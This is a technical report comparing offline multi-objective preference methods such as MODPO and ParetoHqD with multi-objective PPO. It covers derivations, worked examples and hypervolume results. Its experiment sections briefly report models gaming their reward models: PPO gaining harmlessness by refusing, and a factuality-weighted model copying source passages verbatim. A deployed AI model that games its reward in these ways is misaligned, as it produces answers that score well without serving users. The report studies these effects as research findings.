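# How well offline multi-objective preference methods match the Pareto fronts of multi-objective PPO

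## Two ways to train for several objectives, and how their results are compared

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model to balance several qualities, or objectives, that people want in its answers, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These objectives can conflict. When a user asks a dangerous question, for example, a thorough answer is harmful and a refusal is unhelpful. Users disagree about the right balance, so researchers usually train for a range of trade-offs. They describe each trade-off with a weight vector w, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one and specify how much weight each objective gets.

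Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, illustrate the effect of the weights by asking a model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks and other game. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list with a reminder to check local laws and get a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

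Developers can train such models in two ways. In the first, the model writes responses, scorers grade them on each objective, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the model toward responses that received high grades. In the second, developers fit the model directly to a stored set of human comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The second method is simpler and usually cheaper, but researchers disagree about whether it produces equally good trade-offs between objectives.

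### From comparisons to rewards

Both methods start from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label marking which response a person (or another model) preferred. y⁺ denotes the preferred response and y⁻ the other. For multi-objective work, labelers judge each objective separately, so the same two responses can have opposite labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

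Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Panacea* that using one overall label per pair would lose information. They assume that each labeler privately weighs the objectives and reports only an overall preference. Training on the pooled labels then optimizes for the labelers' average weights. If half the labelers give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the model ends up at 0.5, which suits none of them.

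The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into numbers. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these chances.

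A reward model is a network trained to estimate r. Developers typically take a language model, change its output to a single number, and train it to maximize the probability of the observed labels under the Bradley-Terry formula. Multi-objective training needs one reward model per objective. Each model approximates human judgment and can be wrong, particularly on responses unlike those in its training data.

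### The goal that both routes share

A model trained to maximize a reward model's score without restraint soon finds responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. With several objectives, the reward becomes a weighted sum, and the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

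where π is the model in training (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning), π_ref is the reference model, and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence between the two models, so researchers call the whole expression the KL-penalized objective, using "objective" in its mathematical sense. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

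This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the weighted reward, and grows faster when β is smaller. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their weighted rewards differ by 0.5. The best policy makes the better response about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one at β = 0.5, and about 148 times as likely at β = 0.1. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, ran their safety experiments at both settings.

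Computing the solution directly is infeasible because Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, is a sum over every possible response. PPO approaches the solution by trial and error, while offline methods rearrange the formula so that Z(x) cancels.

### One step of multi-objective PPO

Suppose a developer wants a model trained with weights w = (0.7, 0.3), where 0.7 is for helpfulness and 0.3 is for harmlessness. At the start of each training step, the current policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch (64 prompts in the experiments of Lee and colleagues).

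The reward models then score every response. Suppose one response gets 1.2 for helpfulness and −0.4 for harmlessness. Its weighted score is 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.72. If the policy's log-probability for this response exceeds the reference model's by 0.6, and β is 0.2, the KL penalty is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which lowers the score to 0.60.

A reward of 0.60 means little until one knows what to expect on that prompt. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from the prompt and the tokens written so far. (Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model writes.) If the value model predicted 0.35, the response beat expectations by 0.25, and this surplus is its advantage. In practice each token gets its own advantage. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, computes at every token t the surprise

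$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where V is the value model's prediction and s_t the text up to that point. It then adds up the surprises from t onward, shrinking each by a further factor γλ per token of distance. Lee and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 0.95.

Last comes the update. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, within limits. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to the probability it had at sampling time, and A its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

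$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding changes that raise a good token's probability by more than 20% or lower a bad token's by more than 20%. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because a single update could ruin the policy.

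After a few passes over the batch, the developer discards the responses and samples new ones from the updated policy. This makes PPO an on-policy method, meaning it learns from responses sampled from the current model. The feedback therefore always applies to what the model currently writes, but the developer has to keep generating new text throughout training.

Some implementations apply the weights after computing the advantages. Lee and colleagues give their own PPO-trained model a separate value estimate for each objective, compute one advantage per objective, and take the weighted sum. Because the advantage formula is linear, this gives the same result as applying the weights first whenever the single value estimate equals the weighted sum of the separate ones. The learned estimates are approximate, so the results can differ in practice.

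The standard method, which this report calls multi-objective PPO, repeats the whole training run for every weight vector. Papers call it MORLHF, for multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback. Covering eleven trade-offs requires eleven runs and produces eleven models to store.

### The DPO loss and what it removes

Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above, for a single reward, and solved it for the reward instead of the policy:

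$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a probability for each human label, written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Maximizing that probability over the stored pairs gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

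$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If training makes y⁺ ten times as likely as before and leaves y⁻ unchanged, then at β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.58. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

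DPO thus avoids two computationally demanding parts of PPO, generating text during training and using a value model. With one objective, it also needs no separate reward model, because the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model serves as the reward. DPO is an offline method because it learns only from pairs of responses collected beforehand. Its best-known extension to several objectives, MODPO, adds the other objectives' weighted reward differences to the loss as a margin.

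A method can use an offline method's loss and still train on-policy. For example, Lee and colleagues describe a method called MO-ODPO that samples pairs of responses from the current model, marks the one with the higher weighted reward as preferred, and applies the ordinary DPO loss.

### Methods that train fewer models

Multi-objective PPO and MODPO both train one model per weight vector. Four other methods that recur in the comparisons avoid training a separate model for each vector.

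Rewarded Soups (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) runs PPO once per objective from a shared starting model and averages the trained models' parameters in the proportions given by w. Multi-objective decoding (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*) also trains one model per objective but combines their next-token predictions during generation. Rewards-in-Context (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes one model on responses labeled with their reward scores, then repeats the fine-tuning on newly generated responses, leaving out those that score low on every objective. Panacea trains one model with the weight vector built into a small set of added parameters, so users can change the trade-off without retraining.

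| Method | Models to train | Source of training responses | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective PPO | One per weight vector | Current model | On-policy |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | Current model | On-policy |
| MODPO | One per weight vector | Stored pairs | Offline |
| Multi-objective decoding | One per objective | Depends on how the component models were trained | Either |
| RiC | One | Stored responses, then the model's own | Mixed |
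| Panacea | One | Depends on the loss chosen | Either |

A good result for a method marked "either" is evidence about offline training only where the underlying models learned from stored data. Shi and colleagues combined PPO models on a summarization task and an assistant task, and DPO models on a safety task. Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea with reinforcement learning in some experiments, and with DPO or plain supervised fine-tuning in others.

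### Fronts, coverage and hypervolume

To compare methods that produce many models, researchers plot each model as a point whose coordinates are its average scores on the objectives. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. For example, a model at (0.9, 0.2) dominates one at (0.6, 0.1), but models at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) don't dominate each other because each scores higher on one objective. The Pareto front is the set of achievable points that no other achievable point dominates, so improving on one objective from a point on the front means getting worse on at least one other.

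Experiments can only approximate the true Pareto front, using a handful of models. Rame and colleagues point out that a better starting model, better data or better settings could always push the front outward, so it is only defined relative to a training procedure. To measure a front, Yang and colleagues generated responses to 2,000 test prompts for each weight vector, averaged the reward models' scores, and joined the points into a curve. A curve further out is better. Multi-objective PPO takes so much compute that they used only five weight vectors for it, compared with a grid in steps of 0.1 for RiC and Rewarded Soups.

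Zhong and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a weighted sum of the objectives can reach every point on the Pareto front. Given any two policies, a third can follow the first with probability p and the second otherwise, and its average scores lie on the straight line between theirs. The set of achievable scores is therefore convex, so every point on its outer edge is the best one for some weight vector w. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum for each w. Real training satisfies neither condition exactly. Even in theory, evenly spaced weights do not always give evenly spaced points, a result from 1997 that Lee and colleagues cite.

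Researchers are therefore interested in front coverage, which is how much of the range of trade-offs a method's models span, and how evenly. In a three-objective experiment by Zhong and colleagues, most of the Rewarded Soups models clustered in one corner of the plot, so a user who wanted an intermediate trade-off would have had few of them to choose from. Panacea's models were spread across the plot.

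Hypervolume is the area (or, with three or more objectives, the volume) that a front's points dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. Take two models that score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), with the reference point at (0, 0). The first dominates a rectangle of area 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The second dominates a rectangle of the same size, but the two overlap in a square of area 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it adds 0.14 and the hypervolume is 0.32. A third model at (0.6, 0.6) would raise it to 0.48 by filling the gap in the middle, while one at (0.6, 0.1) would add nothing because the first model already dominates it. Hypervolume therefore rises both when a front moves outward and when its gaps are filled. If one set of models dominates another, its hypervolume is always larger, but a larger hypervolume does not prove domination.

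These figures depend heavily on the choice of reference point and the scale of the scores. Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the worst score that any compared method obtained on each objective, so adding a weak method can change every method's figure. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower values are better. On news summarization, they report 0.367 for Rewarded Soups and 0.340 for multi-objective PPO, which is slightly better. For the same starting model and the same two objectives, Zhong and colleagues report a hypervolume of 915 for Panacea trained with reinforcement learning and 0.322 for Panacea trained with DPO. The first figure is based on reward-model scores and the second on the share of labeled pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, so readers cannot use them to judge which kind of training worked better.

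### The question

In a fair comparison, PPO and the offline method start from the same reference model and use the same preference information. PPO relies on reward models that are trained on the stored pairs and can score any number of new responses, while an offline method learns only from the stored responses. Both methods train for the same several weight vectors, and the same scorer evaluates the results on the same prompts. The fronts are then compared by how far out they lie and how many GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) each took to produce.

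Two fronts can cross, so one method may be ahead where helpfulness dominates and the other where harmlessness does. Drift from the reference model also complicates the comparison, because a model can often get a slightly higher reward by moving much further away. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat KL divergence as an extra quantity to minimize, and compare MODPO with multi-objective PPO on the reward each obtains for a given amount of drift.

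## The case that offline training reaches the same front

The main argument for offline training comes from Zhou and colleagues, who released MODPO in October 2023 and published it in the Findings of ACL in August 2024. They claim that MODPO has, in theory, the same optimal solutions as multi-objective PPO. They also report that its front matches or beats PPO's, and that it trains more stably with about a third of the compute.

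The strongest version of the argument is that, for any weight vector, the KL-penalized objective has one optimal policy, and both PPO and MODPO optimize toward it. PPO does so by trial and error, with noise from its sampled responses and advantage estimates, whereas MODPO minimizes a classification loss on fixed data. On this argument, MODPO is easier to optimize, so it should get at least as close to the optimal policy for every weight vector, and therefore along the whole front.

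### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution for a weighted reward, solved for the reward instead of the policy:

$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

With a single reward, this is the equation behind DPO. With several, DPO's next step fails because the labels don't describe the weighted reward. Labelers judged which response was more helpful, or which was safer, but nobody judged which was better at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Zhou and colleagues therefore pick one objective k that has preference pairs and solve for its reward alone:

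$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right)$$

Z(x) then cancels over a pair of responses, just as it does in DPO.

Two substitutions make the result usable. The model in training takes the place of the unknown best policy, and reward models trained beforehand take the place of the other objectives' true rewards. The MODPO loss for one pair is then

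$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - m\right]\right)$$

$$m = \sum_{i \neq k} w_i \big(\hat r_i(x,y^+) - \hat r_i(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here y⁺ is the response labelers preferred on objective k, and r̂ᵢ is the learned reward model for objective i. The margin m measures how strongly the other objectives together favor y⁺.

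Suppose the pairs are labeled for helpfulness and the weights are equal. If the harmlessness model scores the more helpful response 2 points lower than the other, m is −1. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the expression inside σ is 2 and the loss is about 0.13. The label changes the model little because the response's harmfulness offsets its helpfulness. If the more helpful response is instead 2 points safer, m is +1, the loss is about 2.13, and the push toward y⁺ is about seven times as strong.

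The bracket contains objective k's part of the weighted reward difference, which is w_k times the difference in r_k. The labels reflect the difference in r_k itself, so the formula divides the bracket by w_k. When w_k is 1, the margin disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

Developers train the margin reward models once, or download existing ones, and reuse them for every weight vector. They then train one policy per vector, using a loss that adds two lines of code to DPO's. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the margin doesn't restrict what can be learned, because for any true reward on objective k, some policy exactly reproduces the differences in reward between responses.

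As w_k approaches zero, small errors in the bracket produce large gradients, while the labels have less and less bearing on the best policy. A change of 0.18 in the bracket moves the predicted chance of a label from 50% to about 54% when w_k = 1, but to about 86% when w_k = 0.1. The loss is undefined when w_k = 0.

Zhou and colleagues propose avoiding this by replacing the labels on objective k with coin flips and setting the factor 1/w_k to 1. The best prediction for a coin flip is 50%, which the model makes when the bracket is zero. The difference between its log-ratios, multiplied by β, then equals m, which is now the full weighted reward difference, so the result is again the optimal policy. In principle, this lets MODPO work with reward models alone and no human comparisons, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it.

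### A worked example

In a simple example, one prompt has three possible responses, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness. Response A gets (2, 0), B gets (0, 2), and C gets (1.5, 1.5). The reference model gives each a probability of one third, β is 0.5, and the two objectives have equal weight.

The weighted rewards are 1, 1 and 1.5. Dividing by β gives 2, 2 and 3, and exponentiating gives about 7.39, 7.39 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.21 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.58 for C. The expected reward on each objective is about 0.21 × 2 + 0.58 × 1.5 = 1.29, compared with 1.17 for the reference model.

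Always answering C would raise both expected rewards to 1.5, but it would also move the policy further from the reference model. The KL divergence would be about 1.10, which at this β gives a penalty of 0.55 and a total of 0.95, compared with 1.23 for the best policy.

Suppose a developer has a stored set of helpfulness comparisons for all three pairs, with labels that follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a correct harmlessness model to supply the margins. The table gives MODPO's prediction for each pair when the trained model equals the best policy.

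| Pair | How often labelers find the first more helpful | Margin m | Log of the first's probability over the second's | Expression inside σ | MODPO's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 88% | −1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| A, C | 62% | −0.75 | −1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| C, B | 82% | −0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |

For the second row, the expression is (0.5 × (−1) + 0.75) / 0.5 = 0.5. The model prefers C to A even though labelers usually find A more helpful. The margin accounts for this difference.

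Because labelers sometimes disagree, both labels occur for each pair. If labelers choose the first response a fraction p of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly p. The best policy predicts the correct fraction for all three pairs, so no other policy can have a lower loss on any of them. Its average loss is about 0.50, compared with 0.57 for the reference model and 0.70 for a policy that overshoots, with probabilities of 0.05 on A, 0.05 on B and 0.90 on C.

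The same policy minimizes the loss even if some pairs occur more often than others. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves this for single-objective DPO under Bradley-Terry preferences, and it holds here because every pair's loss is lowest at the same policy. The result requires enough pairs to determine how all three responses compare.

Changing the weights moves the optimum along the front. At weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the best probabilities are about 0.52, 0.05 and 0.43, with expected rewards of 1.69 and 0.74. The MODPO loss for those weights has its minimum at the same probabilities.

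### What the equivalence assumes

The example satisfies conditions that real training may not. Some affect whether either method finds the truly best policy, and others affect whether the two methods agree.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test of the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. In the example, the log-odds are 2, −1.5 and −0.5, which meet this condition. If labelers instead preferred A to C 90% of the time, the sum would be about −1.7, and no policy could fit all three pairs, however large the model.

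PPO has the same problem, because its reward models also give each response a single number. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and reinforcement learning still share an optimum when labelers have different preferences, since both fit the same maximum-likelihood reward. That optimum generally doesn't maximize the labelers' average satisfaction. A failure of the Bradley-Terry model therefore makes both methods' results worse, but doesn't necessarily make them differ from each other.

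**Accurate margin rewards.** Reward model errors affect MODPO and PPO similarly. If the harmlessness model scores a response 1 point too high and has a weight of 0.5, the combined reward is 0.5 points too high in MODPO, and also in PPO if it uses the same model. However, MODPO uses the reward model to score only stored responses, while PPO also uses it to score whatever the policy writes.

**Enough data.** Datasets usually contain each pair once, with one label. Wills and colleagues' analysis implies that if a pair always gets the same label, the model can always reduce its loss on that pair further by making the preferred response relatively more likely. A model can learn that a preference holds 62% of the time only by generalizing across many similar pairs.

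This matters for an objection by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and reinforcement learning optimize for the same goal only if the reference model doesn't favor the worse response too strongly. If it does, the best KL-penalized policy still favors that response, whereas DPO, in their account, keeps raising the preferred response's odds against the worse one, relative to the reference model. Their account assumes that each pair is always labeled the same way. With Bradley-Terry labels, the two optima coincide for any reference model that gives every response some probability. If the reference model in the example made A 20 times as likely as C, the best policy would still make A about 7 times as likely as C, and that policy would still minimize the MODPO loss.

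The derivation assumes that the model can represent the best policy. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that when it can't, DPO can lower the average reward, even with unlimited correct labels. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter that moves the first two responses in opposite directions. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third, DPO makes the first more likely because it usually wins. This makes the second response, which is the best, less likely, and the average reward falls below the reference model's. They note that the average reward can't decrease with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

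This is the most serious of the four conditions for the equivalence claim, because when it fails, two methods can learn different policies from identical data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that, for one objective, the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards. Language models have billions of parameters rather than one, but they also have vastly more than three possible responses. The theory doesn't predict how far apart the methods end up in practice or whether PPO finds its own optimum.

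### Safety alignment with simulated labelers

Zhou and colleagues first tested the practical claim on safety. They used 10,000 response pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Each pair has separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is safer. The reference model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter assistant. It had also generated the dataset's responses, so the stored data matched the starting policy well.

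Human labels have no known true reward to evaluate against, so the main experiment simulated the labelers. Zhou and colleagues used two public reward models, trained on the much larger full BeaverTails dataset, as oracles. They relabeled every pair for helpfulness and harmlessness with these oracles, trained the methods on the new labels, and scored the resulting models with the same oracles. MODPO and PPO learned only from the labels, so neither could optimize the oracles' scores directly.

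In the relabeling, the oracle always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, even when the scores were close, whereas the Bradley-Terry labeler assumed in the theory would sometimes choose the other. The labels therefore show which response was better but not by how much, and an unrestricted model could keep reducing its loss forever. How far it goes depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. PPO's reward models learned from similar labels, and the two methods may settle on different reward scales. Using the same β therefore doesn't guarantee the same strength of penalty, so it matters that Zhou and colleagues also measured drift.

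The experiments covered helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with β at 0.1 and 0.5. MODPO's margin reward came from the log-ratios of a harmlessness model trained beforehand with ordinary DPO. That model also served as the endpoint with zero weight on helpfulness, which avoided dividing by zero. Using helpfulness for the margin instead, or a conventional reward model, gave fronts that neither dominated the original front nor were dominated by it.

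Besides PPO, there were three baselines:

- *DPO soups* trains one DPO model on the helpfulness labels and one on the harmlessness labels, then averages their parameters.
- *DPO loss weighting* trains on both sets of labels at once and multiplies each set's loss by its weight.
- *Best-of-n* samples n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest weighted score from the learned reward models.

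The three-response example helps explain why loss weighting and parameter averaging are approximations. Loss weighting averages the label probabilities rather than the rewards. Labelers prefer A to C 62% of the time for helpfulness and 18% for harmlessness, which averages to 40%. Fitting that figure gives probabilities of about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.52, so the policy moves less toward C than it should. Parameter averaging would find the exact optimum in the example if the model had one adjustable log-probability score per response. In a neural network, the parameters affect the outputs in more complicated ways, so the average only approximates the intended policy.

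At β = 0.1, MODPO's front was at least as good as PPO's overall. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and PPO did slightly better on harmlessness. The two obtained about the same reward for a given KL divergence from the reference model, so extra drift doesn't explain MODPO's result. At β = 0.5, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models had also drifted somewhat further. MODPO outperformed both DPO baselines at both settings.

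Best-of-n was harder to match. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so Zhou and colleagues could roughly match MODPO's divergence at β = 0.5 by setting n = 64. At β = 0.1, a match would have required an impractical number of samples, so they stopped at n = 128, which gives a divergence of only about 3.9. Reaching 15, for example, would take around 9 million samples per prompt.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that PPO did well on harmlessness because a model can score highly by refusing to answer, which takes little exploration to discover. Helpful answers are more varied and harder to find by sampling. They also propose that loss weighting interferes with training because it learns two objectives at once from separate, noisy labels, whereas MODPO learns them in stages. Both explanations are plausible, but Zhou and colleagues ran no experiment to isolate either cause.

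### How the plotted points were chosen

Zhou and colleagues evaluated each model every 0.1 epochs until it converged, and they list three epochs of training in their settings. A full run would provide about 30 checkpoints, so runs for six weight vectors would provide about 180. The plots show only the points on each method's front.

Because of this selection, a checkpoint from early in training can appear on the plot even if the final model for the same weight vector was worse. The scores used for the selection are also the ones plotted, and the safety test set had about 500 examples (5% of the data), so some points will be there partly by luck. The rule applied to both methods, but it can favor whichever has more variable scores or passes through more trade-offs during training. A developer who decides in advance to use the final checkpoint could see a different gap between the methods.

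### Human labels and GPT judges

The next experiment used the original human labels, with β at 0.1. Because the oracles no longer represented the labelers, Zhou and colleagues used other language models to compare each trained model's answers with the reference model's. They used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, to judge helpfulness, because GPT-4's content policy prevented it from judging how helpful an answer to a dangerous prompt was. Each judge rated both answers from 1 to 10, and these ratings determined the win rate on each objective.

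This test compared only MODPO and PPO. Zhou and colleagues selected models with a KL divergence of about 15 from the reference model, so neither method could gain by drifting further. MODPO's front was marginally better. The test supports the claim of rough equality in a way the simulation can't, because people supplied the labels and neither judge had provided a training signal.

In sample answers, the weights worked as intended. When asked for the US Secretary of State's home address, the model trained only for helpfulness gave what it presented as a home address. With a helpfulness weight of 0.4, the model gave an office address, and at 0.1 it declined and said the address wasn't public.

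### Long-form question answering

For the second task, models answered questions in several sentences using passages from Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on example answers, then trained it on QA-Feedback, a dataset in which people compared answers overall and marked specific errors. Each experiment balanced overall preference against relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. The weights on overall preference were 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and β was 0.5.

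MODPO took its margins from public reward models, so it needed no reward training. The relevance and factuality models give +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, depending on whether it contains an error. Zhou and colleagues summed these into one score per answer so that both methods received the same kind of reward. The completeness model gives a continuous score.

MODPO's front was ahead of PPO's in all three experiments, at about the same KL divergence. The gap was clearest for relevance and factuality. Zhou and colleagues suggest that combining the coarse +1 and −1 rewards with a continuous preference score made PPO's gradients noisier. The gap was smaller for completeness, as we'd expect from this explanation, but it didn't disappear, so reward type can't be the whole cause.

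These results are weaker evidence than the safety results because the same reward models provided both the training signal and the final scores, so a method could gain by exploiting their mistakes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and chose the larger β to limit it. They also left best-of-n out of the main comparison because it had an unfair advantage: it picked the best of 12 answers using the same reward models that later graded them.

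An answer can score well without being good. When factuality had a weight of 0.9, the model sometimes copied the supplied passages. Asked when Toronto hosted baseball's All-Star Game, it reproduced the encyclopedia text almost word for word, including the score and the pitchers' names, until it was cut off mid-sentence. Copying avoids unsupported statements, so the factuality model does not penalize it.

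### Stated limitations and later responses

Zhou and colleagues note that the coin-flip version is untested and suggest trying more objectives. They also suggest alternatives to a weighted sum for combining objectives, such as the rule used for Llama 2, which switches between a safety reward and a helpfulness reward depending on the case. With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset any loss of safety. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* instead maximizes one main objective while requiring the others to stay above set thresholds.

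*One Model for All* (2026) points out another limitation, which is that MODPO produces separate models for a fixed set of preference weights and doesn't address generalization to new ones. Multi-objective PPO, as usually run, has the same limitation. A developer who already knows the desired trade-off needs only one model, and Zhou and colleagues suggest treating w in that case as an ordinary setting to tune.

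Zhou and colleagues released code that reproduces the safety experiments. For question answering, the repository substitutes a simpler experiment in which MODPO balances human preference against summary length. Anyone checking the larger PPO deficits on question answering therefore has to rebuild more of the experiment.

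## Later comparisons that put offline methods ahead on hypervolume

Zhou and colleagues tested their own method, MODPO, against PPO. More recent comparisons come from groups promoting other methods, who ran PPO, MODPO or both as baselines. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran both in *ParetoHqD*. On an assistant task, MODPO's hypervolume was 34% larger than multi-objective PPO's. RiC did better than MODPO, and their own method, ParetoHqD, did best.

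These results favor offline training less clearly than the ranking suggests. RiC and ParetoHqD both train partly on newly generated responses. Hypervolume also depends on how many models a method contributes, and not all the methods contributed the same number.

### How ParetoHqD selects its data

ParetoHqD (short for "Pareto high-quality data") uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, and it needs very few of them. Gu and colleagues build on an earlier finding that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. They also argue that training on a whole dataset does harm, because most responses have middling scores and a model that imitates them all mostly learns to write middling ones.

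The method first scores every stored response with a reward model for each objective, then keeps the responses that no other response dominates. If there are too few, it adds the undominated responses among the rest, and repeats until it has enough. For eleven weight vectors, the minimum is 550.

From this pool it picks 100 examples for each weight vector. Suppose each objective's scores run from 0 to 1, so that a perfect response would be at (1, 1). The method draws a ray from that corner through the point (w₁, w₂) and takes the examples closest to the ray. Every point on the ray satisfies

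$$\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_2} = \frac{1-w_1}{1-w_2} = \frac{w_2}{w_1}$$

The weights therefore fix the ratio between a response's shortfalls on the two objectives. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the ratio is 3 to 7. A response that scores 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmlessness is on the ray, because it falls short of 1 by 0.15 and 0.35.

Each of the eleven models trains for 200 steps on batches of eight, or 16 passes over its 100 examples. Gu and colleagues add a second stage because so much repetition risks overfitting. They have the three models with weights closest to (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) each answer 10,000 prompts from the dataset, then filter the responses as before. Each of the eleven models then trains on 50 more examples, generated by whichever of the three models best matches its main objective.

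In the second stage, then, the models learn from text that they or closely related models wrote. ParetoHqD samples new responses only once, whereas PPO samples them at every step, but ParetoHqD is still not offline in the sense that MODPO is.

### The results on two tasks

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on two datasets. HH-RLHF has 160,000 prompts to an assistant, with responses that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other has 14,900 Reddit posts with summaries. To evaluate a model, they generated responses to 2,000 test prompts and averaged the scores from public reward models. They had used the same reward models to select ParetoHqD's training data.

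The table shows the hypervolumes on the assistant task, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives.

| Method | Weight vectors | Source of training responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective PPO | 5 | Current model | 0.3777 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | Current model | 0.3605 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 11 | Current model | 0.3545 |
| MODPO | 5 | Stored pairs | 0.5074 |
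| RiC | 11 | Stored, then generated | 0.6325 |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | Stored, then generated | 0.7526 |

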